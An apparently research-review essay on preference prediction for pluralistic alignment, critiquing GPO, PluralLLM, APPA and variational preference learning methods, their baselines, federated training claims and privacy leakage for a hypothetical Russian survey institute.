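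GPO was also the most accurate method on individuals across the 15 survey topics. Each person had answered 30 questions, with 12 used as context and 18 as targets. The comparison included per-person fine-tuning for only one topic, because training about a thousand separate models took too much compute. This is also a reason to use context examples when many new users arrive.

### What the comparisons leave out

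Zhao and colleagues tested the transformer on new groups but not on new questions. Every training group had answered the test questions, so the transformer could learn how people generally answer each one. Repeating those general answers would score well for a new group with typical opinions.

The reported comparisons don't include a baseline that predicts the average of the training groups' answers to the same question. Prompting and per-group fine-tuning can't replace it because they don't use other groups' answers. In-context fine-tuning does, so GPO's 7.1% lead over it on US groups is the fairest of the reported comparisons. This lead indicates that a separate transformer uses the same information better than a fine-tuned language model does. It doesn't show how much GPO's predictions depend on the new group's examples rather than on what it learned about the question during training.

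In the comparison on countries with Alpaca-7B, in-context fine-tuning came third, and the second-place method had no access to other countries' answers. This suggests that in-context fine-tuning made poor use of those answers and was easy to beat.

If Suh and colleagues' Wasserstein distances use the same scale as the alignment score, a rough calculation puts a uniform guess on OpinionQA at about 0.82 and a predictor at the limit set by survey sampling at about 0.97. GPO's score of 0.946 would then be more than four fifths of the way from the uniform guess to that limit. It is unknown how much of this improvement a plain average would have achieved.

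The Nigeria curve is some evidence that GPO uses its context, since an average of the training countries wouldn't improve as Nigerian examples are added. Zhao and colleagues also plot predicted answers to a climate change question for six US groups, and these shift towards each group's actual answers. Neither result includes the control with another group's examples, so Egyptian answers might have raised the score for Nigeria just as much.

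The shares in the context examples were also more precise than a new group could expect, because they came from large surveys. A share near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points when an institute interviews 1,000 people, and 5 points when it interviews 100. The published tests don't vary this sampling error.

### Names and prompts with newer language models

Zhao and colleagues tested the equivalent of telling the predictor that the new group is Russian. For US groups, they embedded a short description of the group and attached it to every token. The scores fell in all three splits, as the table shows. They suggest that the small transformer can't interpret the description of an unfamiliar group because, unlike a language model, it has no general knowledge about groups. This is plausible because the training set, with 40% of 22 groups, contains only about nine descriptions,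 too few to learn how a description relates to opinions.

Language models have such knowledge, and Suh and colleagues made it useful by fine-tuning several models on 3,229 survey questions. Each prompt named a group, and the training target was that group's answer distribution. For the US groups in the training data, the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B closed 46.7% of the gap between prompting and the sampling limit. For age groups, which were not in the training data and supplied no examples, it closed 44.7%.

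These results can't be ranked directly against GPO's, because Suh and colleagues tested on new questions, whereas GPO was trained on other groups' answers to its test questions. Their best model had an average distance of 0.094 on OpinionQA, which looks worse than GPO's 0.054 (one minus 0.946) but came from a harder test. The Russian institute's choice depends partly on whether other countries have already answered its questionnaire. If they have, GPO's setting is the closer match. If the questionnaire is new, GPO's results offer little guidance.

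Prompting with examples did no better in Suh and colleagues' experiments than in the earlier ones. They gave four language models the group's name and five questions similar to the test question, each with its answer distribution. On OpinionQA, all four models did worse than with the name alone. For Llama-3-70B, the strongest, the average distance rose from 0.138 to 0.166, close to the 0.178 of a uniform guess. On questions from another institution's survey, the examples helped two models and harmed the other two.

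Suh and colleagues say that requiring the answer in a rigid data format may have contributed to these failures. Llama-3-70B is also a 2024 model, so the failures are weak evidence about what current language models could infer from a well-written list of Russian survey results. But they do show that an institute can't assume examples will help, and should test whether they improve on predictions made from the group's name alone.

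### Tests on people's choices between responses

A reward model has to score free text, and survey options are a poor substitute. GPO's framework extends to free text by making each context example a pair of responses, labeled with the one the user chose. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) sets out the same task for individual users. From a few of a new user's choices, the model estimates the probability that the user will prefer one unfamiliar response to another.

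*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested GPO on this task with real users. The benchmark combines 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots, with 723 participants in PRISM, an international study of conversations with language models. It reserves half of the users for testing. GPO's pairwise accuracy was modest across three sizes of Llama model.

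| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, no user information | 53.7–56.7% | 51.7–54.4% |
| GPO | 53.9–58.1% | 55.3–56.5% |
| Fine-tuned reward model, not personalised | 68.3–71.5% | 61.7–64.3% |

GPO's margin of error on Chatbot Arena is about four percentage points, so its lowest score there can't be distinguished from guessing. On PRISM, GPO is clearly better than guessing, but a reward model that treats all users alike scores six to eight points higher than GPO.

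The comparison in the last row is unfair to GPO. The reward model was trained on the unfiltered datasets, including the test users' own context choices, while GPO was trained only on users with enough data to personalise (23 on Chatbot Arena and 280 on PRISM). Ryan and colleagues also deliberately made the benchmark hard by keeping only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly. But a method that needs several choices from each training user will often have less data than one that can learn from any user, and on this evidence the extra data helped more than personalisation did.

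The contrast with the surveys probably arises because Chatbot Arena's users wrote their own prompts. Its 1,338 pairs contain 1,170 different prompts, and for almost every test pair, no training user had judged the same responses. GPO therefore could not use what people in general had chosen. It had to infer each person's preferences from about six choices and then recognise the same qualities in unfamiliar text.

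GPO is still a standard baseline, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) includes a version of it. But its high scores from 2023 apply to groups answering questions that other groups have already answered, and don't carry over to new users' choices between free-text responses. Ryan and colleagues' figures are the better guide for a newcomer who needs a reward model.

On PRISM, where participants had given demographic details, GPO was 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points more accurate than a judge that received those details. This result supports using context examples over group labels, but it isn't a clean test because the two methods differ in ways other than the information they use.

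Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, uses a user's past choices to improve the judge's prompt. A language model proposes reasons for those choices. The method tests the reasons on held-out choices, condenses the successful ones into a written description of the user, and selects the most informative past choices as examples. On Chatbot Arena with Llama-3.3-70B, five past choices were enough for SynthesizeMe to beat the judge without user information, and accuracy rose by almost 0.8% with each further choice, up to 15.

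The method also improved accuracy in 12 of 14 combinations of newer language model and dataset, though usually by only one or two percentage points. Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy on Chatbot Arena fell from 68.1% to 66.4%. Ryan and colleagues think this model may have been trained on the published Arena data, which would make its unpersonalised score too high. On PRISM, the model gained about one point and reached 57.8%, so a stronger language model did not make new users' preferences easy to predict.

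### Whether the labels matter

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, ran a control that the earlier work lacks. They studied reward models that receive a user's past choices as text in the prompt, and swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels without changing the responses. A user with the opposite labels has the opposite taste, so a model that bases its predictions on the user's taste should reverse many of them. On average, only 14% of the initially correct predictions changed.

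The models did use the examples in their context. Removing the examples cut training accuracy on one dataset from 97% to 48% for a model based on Qwen, and from nearly 100% to 50% for one based on Llama. The models seem to have relied on clues in the content, such as which questions a user had asked before. Such clues can identify a type of user without showing which responses that user likes, so they work as long as new users resemble the training users but fail when someone asks familiar questions and wants different answers.

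GPO may be less prone to this fault. It joins the label and the response in one token, so the transformer doesn't have to find the label in a long text. Survey respondents also answer the same questions, so the model can't infer a group's preferences from the questions alone. The test is still needed, and anyone with a trained GPO model could run it in minutes by swapping the shares within each context question and checking whether the predictions change.

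Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that makes the label count by construction. It changes a small part of the reward model for each user, the matrix W in selected layers. For each past choice, let k⁺ and k⁻ be the model's internal vectors for the chosen and rejected responses, and let v be a direction derived from the part of the model that computes rewards. The update is

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ,

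where η sets its size. When the model later scores a response with internal vector k, the update adds η v times the dot product of (k⁺ − k⁻) and k. A response that resembles what the user chose moves the output along v, and one that resembles what the user rejected moves it the other way. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the whole adjustment.

For each past choice, this formula is one step of gradient descent. The gradient is simple enough that the model can adapt in a single forward pass, without backpropagation, the more compute-intensive procedure usually used to compute gradients. Wang and colleagues report accuracy up to 5.85 percentage points higher than the best existing methods. However, the new group gets its own weights, which makes the distinction between reading examples and fine-tuning less clear.

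In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) object to fixed weights for a different reason. They argue that if only the input changes, a few examples can't distinguish one user's taste from similar ones, so the model falls back on a coarse approximation. They also acknowledge that parameters trained from scratch on a few examples overfit. A coarse approximation may be all the institute needs for a national survey average, but it is a more serious limitation for individuals with unusual tastes.

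### Choosing which questions to ask

GPO takes whatever examples a group supplies, and Zhao and colleagues chose them at random. The Russian institute can choose its own questions, and some will be more useful for prediction than others, because a question that people in every country answer the same way gives no information about how Russians differ.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) distinguishes three strategies for choosing questions. The simplest is to pick them at random. Uncertainty sampling picks the question whose predicted answer is most uncertain. The third picks the question whose answer would give the most information about the structure behind all the other preferences.

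Expected information gain can distinguish between questions that uncertainty sampling ranks equally. Suppose the predictor considers two answers to a target question equally likely, an uncertainty of 1 bit. It is equally unsure about two candidate questions, so uncertainty sampling can't choose between them. The answer to the first would make the predictor 90% confident in one of the two target answers, while the second is unrelated to the target. The first would therefore reduce the uncertainty about the target to 0.47 bits, an expected information gain of 0.53 bits, and the second has an expected gain of zero.

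In general, for a candidate question q,

gain(q) = H(targets | answers so far) − E[ H(targets | answers so far and the answer to q) ],

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the expectation runs over the answers the model considers possible. Wang, Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, estimate this quantity with a language model trained to predict a respondent's next answer from earlier ones. The model simulates possible answers to each candidate question and measures how much they would narrow its other predictions.

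Ding and colleagues extended the method from one respondent to a group. In each round, their system chooses a question and which group members to ask. A second network, which links people with similar traits and answers, picks a varied sample of members to interview and estimates how the others would have answered. Ding and colleagues trained the system on survey respondents from the southern United States and tested it on respondents from the West. No one appears in both samples, so the split is cleaner than one by demographic label, though the two regions share a country and its political debates.

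In each trial, the system chose from 20 questions to ask and then predicted the members' answers to five others. Questions chosen for information gain led to better predictions than random ones, and the advantage grew from round to round. On a US election survey, with 10% of the group interviewed in each round, the full method was 17.1% more accurate than the best alternative after one question and 12.6% more accurate after four. Planning several questions ahead took much more computation and made almost no difference for the group as a whole.

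Much of the improvement came from filling in answers for members who were not interviewed. When the language model filled them in for each person separately, the results were not reliably better than leaving them blank, so the links between similar people were essential. Interviewing half of the group each time instead of a tenth raised accuracy after four questions only from 48.8% to 50.7%.

*Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) adapts the answer options instead. Its system shows respondents a few alternatives from a longer list, updates its estimate of the group's preferences, and uses that estimate to select the next alternatives to show.

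GPO could use a similar procedure, because its transformer can estimate the answers to any candidate question before the institute asks it. But the estimates of information gain would be based on the training groups. If Russians differ from those groups in ways the training data doesn't cover, the predictor may give low scores to the questions that would reveal the difference. The institute would benefit from choosing some of its questions at random and using some of those answers to check the predictions.

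## The context-reading predictor trained by federated averaging

GPO needs every training country's survey records on one machine, which a consortium of survey institutes wants to avoid. In *PluralLLM*, published in March 2025, Srewa and colleagues kept GPO's transformer, which estimates a group's answers from a few of its other answers, but trained it by federated averaging. They tested it on groups that, like the Russian institute, had sent the server no updates.

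### Training countries and evaluation countries

The data came from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, and the groups were the same subset that Zhao and colleagues had used. Srewa and colleagues assigned 60% of the groups to training and 40% to evaluation. If the subset was all 14 of GPO's countries, they trained the model on eight or nine and evaluated it on only five or six.

Each training country was one client and took part in all 1,300 communication rounds. In each round, it trained its copy of the transformer for six local epochs. In each epoch, it drew some of its own questions as context and others as targets, and adjusted the copy to predict the targets. The server then averaged the copies, weighting each by its country's number of examples, and sent the result to both the training and evaluation countries.

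Evaluation countries only used the model. Every ten rounds, the experimenters compared its predictions for these countries with the countries' actual answers. They averaged all results over four runs with different random seeds.

For comparison, they also trained the transformer centrally for 1,300 epochs. In each epoch, they went through the training countries one at a time and updated the model after each. They report that the federated predictor's mean alignment score on evaluation countries was about 4% higher than the centrally trained model's, that it converged "46% faster", and that its Fairness Index, which measures how evenly the scores are spread across groups, stayed close to 1.

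### The 4% improvement

The printed formula for the alignment score lacks a "one minus", so taken literally it would make this result a deterioration. The omission is almost certainly a mistake, since Srewa and colleagues included the "one minus" when they defined a similar score in *APPA*.

The size of the improvement also makes it more plausible that they used the Jensen-Shannon distance than the divergence. Zhao and colleagues used the distance and reported a score of 0.820 for GPO on countries, with the same embedding model and a 60% split. A 4% increase would bring that to 0.853. Under the divergence, the same predictions would probably have scored about 0.96, and a 4% increase would have made them almost perfect.

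Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gain. The standard deviation across seeds in GPO's 60% split was 0.004, about an eighth of the gain. Unequal amounts of training are a more serious problem. Over 1,300 rounds, each country in the federated run trained for 7,800 local epochs, while the centralised model trained on each country's data 1,300 times.

The centralised model also seems to have still been improving when training stopped. Srewa and colleagues define convergence as the point where the loss reaches 95% of its final value, which presumably means 95% of the total reduction. The centralised run reached that point at epoch 1,180 of 1,300. A loss that fell in a straight line until the last epoch would reach it at epoch 1,235, so the centralised loss can't have levelled off much earlier. A longer centralised run might have closed some or all of the gap, but they don't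 report one.

The order of training may matter too. Zhao and colleagues drew a training group at random for each step. In the comparison run, the model was trained on one country after another, so it ended every epoch having just adjusted to the last one. That could explain part of the fluctuation in the centralised scores, which was larger than in the federated ones.

The result does support the weaker claim that keeping the records apart did not make the predictor worse for countries outside the training set, at least compared with this centralised run. The consortium may not need a stronger claim.

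### How much faster

The 46% figure comes from comparing 634 rounds with 1,180 epochs. A round contains six local epochs per country, while a centralised epoch visits each country only once, so rounds and epochs represent different amounts of work. The table converts them, assuming eight training countries and one model update per country in each epoch.

| Until convergence | Federated | Centralised |
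|---|---|---|
| Rounds or epochs | 634 | 1,180 |
| Updates on each country's data | 3,804 | 1,180 |
| Updates on all countries' data together | 30,432 | 9,440 |
| Updates that must run one after another | 3,804 | 9,440 |

The federated run needed about 3.2 times as much total computation as the centralised one. It could still finish sooner, because eight institutes can train at once, whereas the centralised model trains on one country at a time. It would take about 60% less time if sending the parameters back and forth were instantaneous. But every institute has to upload its parameters in each of the 634 rounds, and a slow connection at one of them would hold up the rest.

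The convergence points also have different targets, because each run's threshold depends on its own final loss. By this definition, a run that stops improving early converges quickly even if its loss is still high. That did not happen here, because the federated loss was lower throughout, but a better comparison would count the updates each method needs to reach the same loss.

None of this affects the Russian institute much, because training happens once, before it arrives. The institute only has to download the trained model and run the transformer once per prediction.

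### What the test leaves open

The Russian institute would first want to know how many survey questions it has to ask. Srewa and colleagues don't state how many context examples the evaluation countries supplied, so a reader can't tell whether the reported accuracy requires 10 questions or 100. GPO used 15 context examples with the same embedding model, and the federated experiments may have too.

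They also don't report scores for individual countries. One chart shows two evaluation groups' answers to a single question, where the federated predictor comes closer to the survey than the centralised one. All other results are averages over the five or six countries. The Fairness Index gives little information about individual countries, because it would stay near 1 even if one country scored far below the others. Federated training's reported advantage over centralised training on this index was 0.04%.

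The most important omission is a run of the predictor without context examples. As in GPO's experiments, the countries were new but the questions were not, so the transformer could have learned how people in general answer each question. Srewa and colleagues compare the federated predictor only with the centralised one, which could have learned the same thing. They don't compare it with the average of the training countries' answers or test it with another country's examples. Their results therefore can't show how much of the accuracy comes from adapting to the new country.

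Federated training adds a reason to check whether the transformer uses the context. The transformer has to learn to use the context to tell countries apart, but each client has data from only one country. During local training, the American client's copy can lower its loss by memorising American answers, and nothing in the American data penalises it for ignoring the context.

A small example shows that federated averaging can still teach the model to use the context. Suppose 80% of people favour the economy in a country where people worry about unemployment, and 40% do in a country where they don't. The model predicts b + w·c, where c is +1 for the first country and −1 for the second, b is a general level and w is the weight given to the context. It starts with b = 60 and w = 0, so it predicts 60% for both.

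The first country's data are 20 points above the model's prediction. Gradient descent changes b and w by equal amounts and arrives at b = 70 and w = 10. The second country's data are 20 points below the prediction, and the same procedure arrives at b = 50 and w = 10. The server averages the two copies and gets b = 60 and w = 10, so the changes to the general level (b) cancel and only the change to the use of context (w) remains. The next round raises w to 15, and further rounds bring it towards 20, where the model predicts correctly for both countries.

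A six-layer transformer may not behave like this two-number model. With many local epochs, what the copies memorise may not cancel out when they are averaged, and the averaged predictor would then rely on the context less than a centralised one does. Centralised training also reaches the right answer in the example, after two updates, so the cancellation explains why averaging works but not why it would work better than centralised training.

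### Why averaging might help

Some evidence from other fields makes a real advantage conceivable. Engineers who train one model on several processors often let each processor update its own copy for a while and then average the copies, a procedure called local stochastic gradient descent (local SGD). The procedure is the same as federated averaging, but the motive is not privacy, and the processors usually draw on the same pool of data.

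*Don't Use Large Mini-Batches, Use Local SGD* (2018) compares local SGD, used in the later phase of training, with ordinary large-batch training on a small image classifier. Local SGD ended in flatter minima, where small changes in the parameters barely raise the loss. A model in a flat minimum tends to do better on new data, because the loss surface for new data is usually a slightly shifted version of the one for the training data, and a small shift raises the loss less where the surface is flat.

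In the experiments in *Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?* (Gu, 2023), local SGD had an advantage only when the learning rate was small and training was long enough. The paper also derives an equation for the long-run behaviour of local SGD with a small learning rate. Once the model is close to a set of minima, the randomness of the updates makes it drift along that set, and the drift towards flatter regions can be stronger with local SGD than with SGD.

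PluralLLM may have trained for long enough, at 1,300 rounds, but nobody has shown that its learning rate of 0.0003 is small in this sense. Its clients also hold different data, unlike processors that share a pool of data, and it uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's updates.

*Improving Federated Learning Personalization via Model Agnostic Meta Learning* (2019) offers a different explanation. Meta-learning trains a model to perform well after adapting to a new task with a few examples, and the paper presents experiments in which federated averaging already has this effect. A plausible reason is that the server averages the results of several local training steps, which moves the shared model towards weights from which local training works well. But a new group benefits from this only if the model is also trained locally on its data. PluralLLM does no local training for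 its evaluation countries. The weights stay frozen, and only the context changes.

Averaging may also help simply by reducing random error. Every local copy carries some error from the random choice of context and target questions. If eight copies have independent errors of equal size, their average has an error about a third as large. A centralised run can get the same benefit by averaging its own parameters over the last few epochs or by lowering the learning rate towards the end.

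An experimenter could separate these explanations without new data:

- Train the centralised model for 7,800 epochs. If it catches up with the federated one, the advantage came from extra training.
- Average the centralised model's parameters over its last epochs. If that closes the gap, federation as such contributed nothing.
- Split the data among eight clients so that each holds some questions from every country, instead of one country each. If the gain survives, it comes from averaging and does not depend on dividing the data by country.
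- Vary the local epochs from one to six while keeping the total number of updates fixed, and measure each version with and without context examples.

Repeating the comparison with different held-out countries matters at least as much. Leaving out one country at a time would take 14 runs of each method and give every country its own score. If federated training scored higher in 12 or 13 of the 14 countries, it would be hard to attribute the result to a lucky split.

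### What the new group discloses

In the simplest arrangement, the Russian institute downloads the predictor, enters its survey results on its own computer and sends nothing back. The server's operator learns only that someone in Russia downloaded a model. A country that takes part in training sends 1,300 sets of parameters, each of which can leak something about that country's records.

To keep this advantage, the institute also has to compute the embeddings itself. PluralLLM's transformer takes its input vectors from Alpaca-7B, a language model whose seven billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a single good graphics card. If the institute used an embedding service instead, it would reveal its questions to the service, although not the answers. It also can't substitute a newer language model, because the transformer was trained on Alpaca's vectors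 and wouldn't work with another model's.

If the consortium hosts the predictor on its server and newcomers send their examples there, the survey results leave the institute in plain form. Even *PluralLLM*'s evaluation design assumes a small disclosure, since Srewa and colleagues describe using feedback from the evaluation groups to judge the shared model. A score from each country every ten rounds amounts to 130 numbers. The consortium could learn little about Russian opinions from these scores, but if it used them to decide when to stop training, Russia would no longer be a completely unseen group.

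The predictor is trained to complete a group's answers from a few examples, and its training data includes American answers. Someone who enters published American results may therefore get good estimates of answers that the US institute has kept private. This is seldom alarming for national averages, but it would matter more if each client were a company or a single person.

The disclosure grows once a server uses the newcomer's predictor to train a language model. In the systems that Srewa and colleagues built after *PluralLLM*, the server sends each group a batch of the language model's outputs, and the group returns a reward for each. These rewards can reveal a good deal about the predictions used to compute them, although *APPA* describes the exchange as preserving the privacy of the federated setting because no raw preference data leave the group.

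Suppose the Russian predictor puts support for the economy at 83% on the question about democracy and the economy. The language model first estimates 50%. With the Wasserstein reward, the institute returns 1 − |0.83 − 0.50| = 0.67. The server knows its own model's estimate, so it can conclude that the Russian figure is either 83% or 17%. Later the language model estimates 60%, and the institute returns 0.77. Only 83% fits both rewards, so the server now knows the predicted share exactly. The better the predictor is, the closer that share is to the true one. Questions with more options take more rewards, but training provides many.

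A protocol that showed the server only the sum of all groups' rewards would hide the individual shares. The adaptive weighting in *APPA* rules this out because the server has to track how well each group has done so far. The institute therefore has to decide whether the shares are sensitive. Revealing them would do little harm to a pollster that publishes its results anyway.

### From predictions to a language model's answers

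So far, only the predictor has adapted. It predicts that about 83% of Russians would put the economy first, which is all the Russian institute needs for a survey estimate. A chatbot's answers to Russian users have not changed. Changing them is a separate step that takes additional resources and introduces its own errors.

The least intrusive option is to choose among sampled answers, as Zhao and colleagues propose for GPO. The user sees the answer that the predictor rates highest for the group. The language model's weights stay fixed, and the whole procedure can run at the institute. A Brazilian institute can apply its own predictor to the same language model, so the two institutes don't have to compromise.

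Choosing the top-rated answer from a batch requires the language model to generate several answers for each one shown, and the predictor can only choose from what the model produces. If one answer in twenty has a quality that Russians value, a batch of eight contains such an answer about 34% of the time, and a batch of 32 about 81%. But the larger the batch, the more likely the top-rated answer is to be one that the predictor overrates. Always taking the top answer also favors the majority within the group. If 83% of Russians prefer one kind of answer, the other 17% will rarely see the kind they prefer.

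The group can instead use its predictor as a reward model and fine-tune its own copy of the language model by reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues suggest using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for such fine-tuning, when running a second model alongside the language model is impractical. This also yields a model for one group only, but it requires far more computation than adapting the predictor.

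Neither option has been tested on free text. The experiments in *Group Preference Optimization* and *PluralLLM* cover multiple-choice questions, and a transformer trained on survey shares has not been trained on ratings of chatbot replies. The consortium would first have to run the federated training on such ratings. Good results on surveys do not guarantee good results on ratings, since GPO predicted individual users' choices between replies with only modest accuracy.

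### One shared model trained on pooled rewards

In December 2025, Srewa and colleagues connected PluralLLM to a language model in a different way. Their study of preference aggregation treats each country as a client with a PluralLLM predictor. The server holds one language model, Gemma-2B-it, and first fine-tunes it on preferences averaged over the population. Then it repeats the following steps:

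1. The language model reads survey questions and estimates how people would divide over the options. In a second version of the task, it ranks the options.
2. Each country's predictor estimates that country's answers, and the country returns a reward for how well the language model's output matches them.
3. The server merges the rewards into one number per question and updates the language model by PPO.

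Because the question in the prompt is what "a typical group" would choose, with no country named, the trained model gives Americans and Russians the same estimate. Choosing answers with each group's own predictor can give them different estimates. Pooling can at best produce a compromise, and how good it can be depends on how much the countries disagree.

On the question about democracy and the economy, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. With a Wasserstein reward and a plain average over the three countries, the best single estimate is the middle figure, 49%. It gives rewards of 0.92 for the United States, 1.00 for Turkey and 0.66 for Russia. If the server maximises the lowest reward instead, the best estimate is 62%, halfway between the American and Russian figures. Russia's reward rises to 0.79, the same as America's, and the average falls from 0.86 to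 0.82. Any way of merging the rewards that raises Russia's also lowers America's.

The study compares the average, the minimum and the maximum with an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries whose past alignment scores are low. Each country's weight is proportional to exp((1 − h)/0.1), where h is its past alignment score. For two countries with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the weights are 12% and 88%.

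Srewa and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the adaptive rule is consistently the fairest. When the reward was the Wasserstein distance, the adaptive rule, the average and the minimum all reduced the mean distance from 0.10 before PPO to 0.05, and all ended with a distance of 0.06 for the worst-served country. In the ranking task with its recommended reward, the adaptive rule had the best average score, 0.61 against 0.58 for plain averaging, but plain averaging scored slightly higher for the worst-served country, 0.47 against 0.45. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the worst country's score, but in the results table 0.61 is the average.

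*APPA*, the successor system from April 2026, shows a clearer advantage, but its headline figure, a 28% improvement over plain averaging for the worst-off group, is not typical. That figure matches one model's result on the ranking task, where the group's score rose from 0.36 to 0.46. When the same model estimated answer shares for countries, the worst-off group's score rose from 0.81 to 0.84, or about 4%.

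All these scores measure agreement with PluralLLM, because its predictions are the targets in both training and evaluation. In *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues explain that each country answered only some of the questions, so real shares are missing for many combinations of country and question. That is a good reason to train on predictions, but the results could still be checked against the real shares where they exist, and neither study reports doing so.

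Without that check, the reported score doesn't show the predictor's errors. Suppose the language model is 0.05 away from the predictor's estimates, as in the December study, and the predictor is 0.15 away from a country's true answers. The language model is then between 0.10 and 0.20 away from the true answers, but the reported score reflects only the 0.05. If the predictor also understates the differences between countries, a single compromise will seem to suit everyone. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the survey data may make alignment across groups relatively easy, and they call for tests with sharper conflicts.

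Neither study held out a group, so their results don't measure how well the finished language model would serve a country that joins later. The December experiments used all available countries and computed the average and minimum over the countries that supplied rewards. *APPA* reserved 20% of the data for testing, but its scores also cover only the training groups.

A new group could still join before language-model training ends. The Russian institute could download the frozen predictor, supply its own context examples and start returning rewards. Nobody has tested this, and the adaptive rule would need to change first. *APPA* starts every group with a past score of zero. If Russia joined with that score while eight other countries had scores of 0.8, it would receive more than 99% of the weight in its first round. For a while, the language model would learn almost entirely from the predictor's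 guesses about Russia, even though the predictor was trained without Russian data.

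## Inferring a latent preference vector for a new client

PluralLLM takes as input the share of a group that chose each answer. A new client may instead have a few dozen records of which of two replies someone preferred. Variational preference learning (VPL; Poddar et al.) needs only these pairwise choices. Its encoder maps them to a latent preference vector z, which the reward model takes as an extra input. A new client labels some pairs, runs them through the trained encoder once and keeps the resulting z.

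A client can compute z once and then store it, send it to a server or compare it with another client's, whereas GPO has to process a group's examples again for every prediction.

### From choices to a vector

With z as an input, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

P(A preferred to B | z) = sigmoid(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

Suppose z is a single number and the reward is z times a length score, which is +1 for a detailed reply and −1 for a short one. For a client with z = 1.5, the detailed reply's reward is 3 higher than the short one's, and the model predicts that this client will pick the detailed reply 95% of the time. For a client with z = −1.5, the model uses the same weights and predicts 5%. In the experiments with language models, z had 512 or 1,024 dimensions, and training determined what they represented.

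The encoder computes z in four steps:

1. A language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding.
2. A small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and the rejected response into one vector per pair.
3. An attention layer combines the vectors of all the client's pairs.
4. The output is a mean μ and a variance σ² for each dimension of z.

The encoder outputs a distribution because a few choices leave a client's preference uncertain. A client that picked the shorter reply in all four pairs might get a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two replies in each pair were equally long, the choices would provide no evidence about length preference, and the encoder should return a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. Values of z drawn from this second distribution fall on both sides of zero, so the average prediction stays close to 50%.

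In training, the encoder reads some of a user's choices, and the reward model predicts another choice by the same user. The two networks together maximise

E_{z∼q}[ log P(choice | z) ] − β · KL( q(z | choices) ‖ p(z) ),

where q is the encoder's distribution and p is the prior, a fixed or learned distribution that describes z before anyone has made a choice. The first term rewards fit. The second penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the prior is a standard normal distribution, the KL divergence is

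½ Σ_k ( μ_k² + σ_k² − log σ_k² − 1 ).

The client with mean −1.5 and variance 0.25 costs 1.44, and a client with mean 0 and variance 1 costs nothing.

The penalty is there partly to help with new clients. Without it, the encoder could put each training client in a separate, narrow region, and the reward model would learn to predict rewards only in those regions, while a new client's z might fall between them. The prior keeps the distributions broad and close together, so the reward model has to give similar rewards for neighbouring values of z.

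### What the VPL experiments show about newcomers

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on UltraFeedback, a collection of responses with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each simulated user always preferred the response with the higher score on one quality. With two users and a reward model based on GPT-2, VPL picked the right response in 74.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a single shared reward. With four users, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The settings listed for these experiments give β as 0, so the prior played no part and these results are not evidence that it helps.

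The test used the same users as training and changed only the choices that the encoder read. Those choices came from a fixed pool of 100 labelled pairs for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama-2-7B. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a survey from which each new user answers two to eight questions. A new client therefore can't just supply its existing records. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and would like to remove it.

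The VPL experiment that comes closest to testing a real newcomer flipped some of the labels that the encoder read. This imitates new users who share a familiar preference but don't answer exactly as the training users did. VPL still beat the alternatives when a quarter of the labels were flipped, and it was more robust when the encoder read longer lists of choices. With half the labels flipped, the choices carry no information, and VPL did about as well as the shared reward model.

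If the Russian institute pools the choices of many people who split 75 to 25 on what they want from a reply, the encoder receives about as many contradictory labels as in the 25% test. A 55 to 45 split would give it almost no usable information.

The institute can also choose which pairs to ask about. Because the encoder's output includes a measure of uncertainty, VPL can search in advance for the set of pairs whose labels would reveal most about z. For a set of eight pairs, the search has to run the encoder on all 256 possible combinations of answers, but the search is needed only once for each trained model. In simulated navigation, choosing pairs this way halved the number of questions needed to reach the same performance. Poddar and colleagues suggest that the approach could also work for language models.

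### When the vector carries no information

The encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by returning the prior for every client. Then z is random noise, the reward model learns to ignore it, and the encoder gets no gradient that would make z more informative. In this failure, called posterior collapse, the model still produces a z for each new client but predicts the same preferences for all of them.

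The penalty is harder to offset when a client has few pairs. In the federated objective of Koo and colleagues, the fit term is summed over all of a client's pairs, while the penalty is added once. Suppose a useful z has a penalty of 1.44, as in the example above, and β is 1. For a client that picks short replies 60% of the time, predicting 60% instead of 50% lowers the average loss by only 0.02 per pair. The total reduction in loss exceeds the penalty only once the client has 72 pairs.

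Koo and colleagues argue that this is why VPL collapses in federated learning, where each client has few examples. But their experiments used a β of 0.01, which reduces the penalty in the example to 0.014. That is less than the gain from a single pair, so the size of the penalty is unlikely to fully explain the collapse.

The other argument, that clients learn in isolation, may matter more. A client with only one kind of preference can fit its data by shifting the shared reward model, without using z. In the earlier example with two countries, the model learned to use the context c through federated averaging because c was +1 for one country and −1 for the other. A VPL encoder has to learn that difference itself. If it returns the same value of c for both countries, their changes to the weight on c cancel as well, and the averaged model still doesn't use c.

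Collapse also happens without federation. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained VPL centrally on two Llama 3 models and found that it often learned an uninformative z. They suspect two causes. The first is that choices are noisy and long texts are hard to compress into one vector, so z is unreliable at first and the reward model learns to ignore it. The second is that the reward model sees the complete prompt and response, which may let it fit the choices well enough without z.

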